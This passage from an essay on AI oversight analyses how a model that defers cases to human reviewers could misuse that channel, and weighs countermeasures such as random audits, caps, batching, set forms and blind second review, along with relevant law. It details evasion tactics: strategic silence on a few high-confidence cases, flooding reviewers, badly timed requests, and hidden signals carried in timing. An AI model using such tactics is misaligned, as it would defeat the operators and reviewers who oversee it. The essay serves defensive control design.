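In the mammography study, the AI system tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal, but radiologists still read all of them and found 20 cancers. If they had read only a random tenth, they would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one of these cancers, but on average they would have found 2 and left 18 undetected. Reading that tenth would have taken one radiologist about 168 hours, at the average of 39 seconds per examination.

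Those misses don't mean the system was harmful. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that even if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate in the AI group would have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI. Similarly, when an audit finds a case the model should have passed on, it doesn't show why the model kept it.

The figures in the table hold only if auditors recognise every bad case they check. If they missed 30%, as people did with rare targets in the visual search experiment, the chance of a hit would fall from 88% to 77% for 20 cases and from 27% to 20% for three.

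A system that wanted to cause harm by staying silent would do best to report high confidence on a few important cases. Gibbs and colleagues' theory covers this situation. If errors occur even at the highest confidence level and cases can arrive in any order, no method that keeps escaped errors to 10% can guarantee leaving more than 10% of cases unchecked. The confidence scores then don't help, and the operator might as well check a random 90% of cases.

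Auditors with limited time should check the most dangerous cases at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose a model keeps 10,000 cases, of which 200 could cause serious harm, and auditors have time for 1,000 checks. If they check all 200 dangerous cases and a random 800 of the others, they will examine every withheld deferral among the dangerous cases. If there are 20 withheld deferrals among the ordinary cases, the chance of checking at least one of them falls only to 82%, from 88% when all 1,000 checks are random.

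In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recommend something similar for audits that test whether researchers understand the AI-written work they approve. If 5% of projects would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. They say that at lower failure rates, auditors also need to look for signs of risk. For deferrals, the operator has to identify the dangerous cases without relying on the model, and will miss any danger that nobody foresaw.

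### Warnings and fallbacks

Advance warning, which Cohen proposed for inattentive drivers, works best when something outside the model sets the time of the handoff, such as a planned motorway exit or the end of a shift. If the model issues the warnings, it can still choose a bad moment for them or fail to give them. Warnings also can't cover sudden hazards. False alarms take up people's time and may lead them to ignore real warnings.

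Audits, by contrast, should come with little notice. Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping an audit secret from researchers while the auditors prepare, then holding the meeting before the researchers have time to fill gaps in their understanding. An operator who warns reviewers about coming work should similarly keep the model from learning which cases auditors will check.

A safe fallback determines what happens if nobody answers, as the minimal risk manoeuvre does in Level 3 cars. It makes a badly timed request less harmful, but only if the system can't achieve its goal by going unanswered. In the simulated court reviews in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to decide whether each case met a list of requirements. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If a real court used that rule, a system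 could get a doubtful case approved by sending it to someone too busy to finish.

Bodkin and colleagues instead propose that work stop when an audit meeting is overdue and resume only after the meeting takes place. This removes the benefit of avoiding the auditors, but it lets anyone who can keep people from answering halt the work. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was for some of the Waymo cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco blackout.

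### Caps, fixed times and set forms

A cap on requests prevents flooding. If a reviewer can clear 60 requests an hour and receives 50, the queue formula gives an average wait of about 5 minutes. Capping requests at 50 an hour would stop the queue from growing much longer. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) also warn in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* that too many signals can hide the important ones.

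But a cap on requests gives the model an excuse not to ask. Suppose it may ask 50 times a day and 60 cases deserve a human decision. If it decides the other 10 itself, the operator can see from its log only that it obeyed the limit. It could also use up its requests on trivial cases before an important one arrives. The operator can instead put the extra cases on hold, which delays them, or exempt the most dangerous actions from the cap. If the model decides which actions are exempt, though, it can again flood reviewers with requests.

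Fixed delivery times make it harder for a model to choose when a request arrives or to signal through the timing. If the operator delivers requests once an hour, an outsider who sees only the size of each batch learns much less than one who sees which cases were deferred. For 100 cases, the batch size can carry at most 6.7 bits, compared with up to 29 for the pattern of deferrals at a 5% deferral rate. An operator could remove the remaining signal by sending exactly ten requests every hour and filling the empty places with random cases. These would also serve as spot checks, but with an average of five real requests an hour, half the reviewers' work would be on filler.

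If requests are delivered in hourly batches, each one waits half an hour on average before anyone sees it. That delay may be fine for a loan application, but not for a self-driving car that needs help at a junction. If urgent requests can skip the batch, the model regains some control over timing by choosing which requests to mark as urgent.

Batching also makes the operator learn from audits later. In Gibbs and colleagues' method, the threshold can change only between batches. With up to 100 cases in a batch, the bound in the earlier example rises from 30/n to 1,020/n, so it takes 34 times as many errors to get the same guarantee.

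A fixed form limits how far the model can slant a question and leaves less room for hidden messages. A form with three confidence levels and eight possible reasons can carry at most 4.6 bits, compared with up to 475 for 100 characters of free text. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw one of only three probabilities were right 72.5% of the time, and those who saw the AI's exact estimate were right 72.3% of the time, so the simpler signal did not measurably reduce accuracy.

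Checking a factual statement is fairly simple, though. Jalaeian and colleagues say that categories and pop-up messages suit simple, predictable situations, while complex and uncertain ones need more context, and deferred cases are often uncertain. The model can still tick a misleading box, and even an honest, simple question can get a wrong answer, as the Waymo car's question about the school bus did.

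### A reviewer who doesn't see the model's framing

A second reviewer can help if they see the original case but not the model's question or suggestion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations made people more willing to say yes even when their overall performance stayed the same, so an operator who tracked only performance would miss the change.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends getting reviewers' independent judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation. It also suggests that reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and that auditors check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

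One feature of the German mammography system alerted radiologists only after they had read the images without AI help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the system rated the images highly suspicious, it showed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts were useful even though they came after the radiologist's own reading.

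Hiding the AI's opinion altogether can reduce accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, it lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9% when people decided every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, hiding its opinion made almost no difference (74.7% instead of 74.9%). A blind second review therefore seems better suited to the cases a model defers than to every case.

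If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad cases independently, only 9% of bad cases get past both. The real figure will usually be higher, because the same blurred image or missing document can mislead both reviewers. A second reviewer also can't correct for the model's choice of which cases to defer, or for important information the model left out of the case file.

### Where the measures conflict

The table shows how each measure affects the five misuses. "Worse" means the measure makes the misuse easier or more harmful, and a dash means it has little direct effect.

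| Measure | Bad moment | Too many requests | Silence | Slanted question | Hidden signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger outside the model | Helps | Helps | Helps | – | Helps |
| Random share to humans | – | Worse | Helps | – | Helps a little |
| Audits of kept cases | – | – | Helps | – | – |
| Advance warning | Helps | Worse if false alarms are common | – | – | – |
| Safe fallback | Helps | Mixed: a flood can halt work | – | – | – |
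| Cap on requests | – | Helps | Worse | – | Helps a little |
| Fixed or batched delivery | Mixed: delays urgent help | Helps a little | – | – | Helps |
| Set form | – | Helps a little | – | Helps | Helps |
| Blind second reviewer | – | Worse | – | Helps | – |

These ratings are judgements based on how the measures work, since nobody has tested all nine together. A measure rated "helps" can still fail. All three that help with silence are weak against a model that stays silent in only a few well-chosen cases, unless the trigger or the audit happens to cover them.

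Many of the conflicts arise because staff time is limited. Suppose a team can review 60 requests an hour and receives 45. If every request needs a second reviewer, the team can finish only 30 an hour, and the queue keeps growing. Giving one request in five a blind second review would add 9 reviews an hour, for a total of 54. The team could keep up but would have little time left for random checks.

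Random checks also conflict with caps. If they count towards the same limit as the model's own requests, they leave the model fewer chances to ask. Separate limits avoid this, but the operator then has to make sure the team can handle the work if both limits are reached at once.

### What the law requires

Some legal rules already take part of the choice away from the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal institutions must follow. For systems in its top two impact levels, the directive requires people to be involved at specific points and a human to make the final decision. A model can't avoid this by reporting high confidence. But if a person has to decide every case, the workload may lead them to approve cases routinely, and the model may still influence their decisions through what it shows them.

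The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The rule doesn't say how a system should choose which cases to bring to their attention.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The article doesn't require either person to judge the match without seeing the system's suggestion.

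These EU requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Most systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

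*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. An operator can buy a system with a good override button and still give reviewers so many cases that they don't have time to think about any of them.

Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. The documents commonly call for testing and human oversight, and some British guidance recommends sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers or testing the triggers for handing over to a person. But the documents leave organisations to make important choices about how review works, and don't consistently require them to report how cases reach a reviewer. A public body could therefore have competent reviewers with full authority to overrule the system, but use a poorly chosen confidence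 score to select the cases they see.
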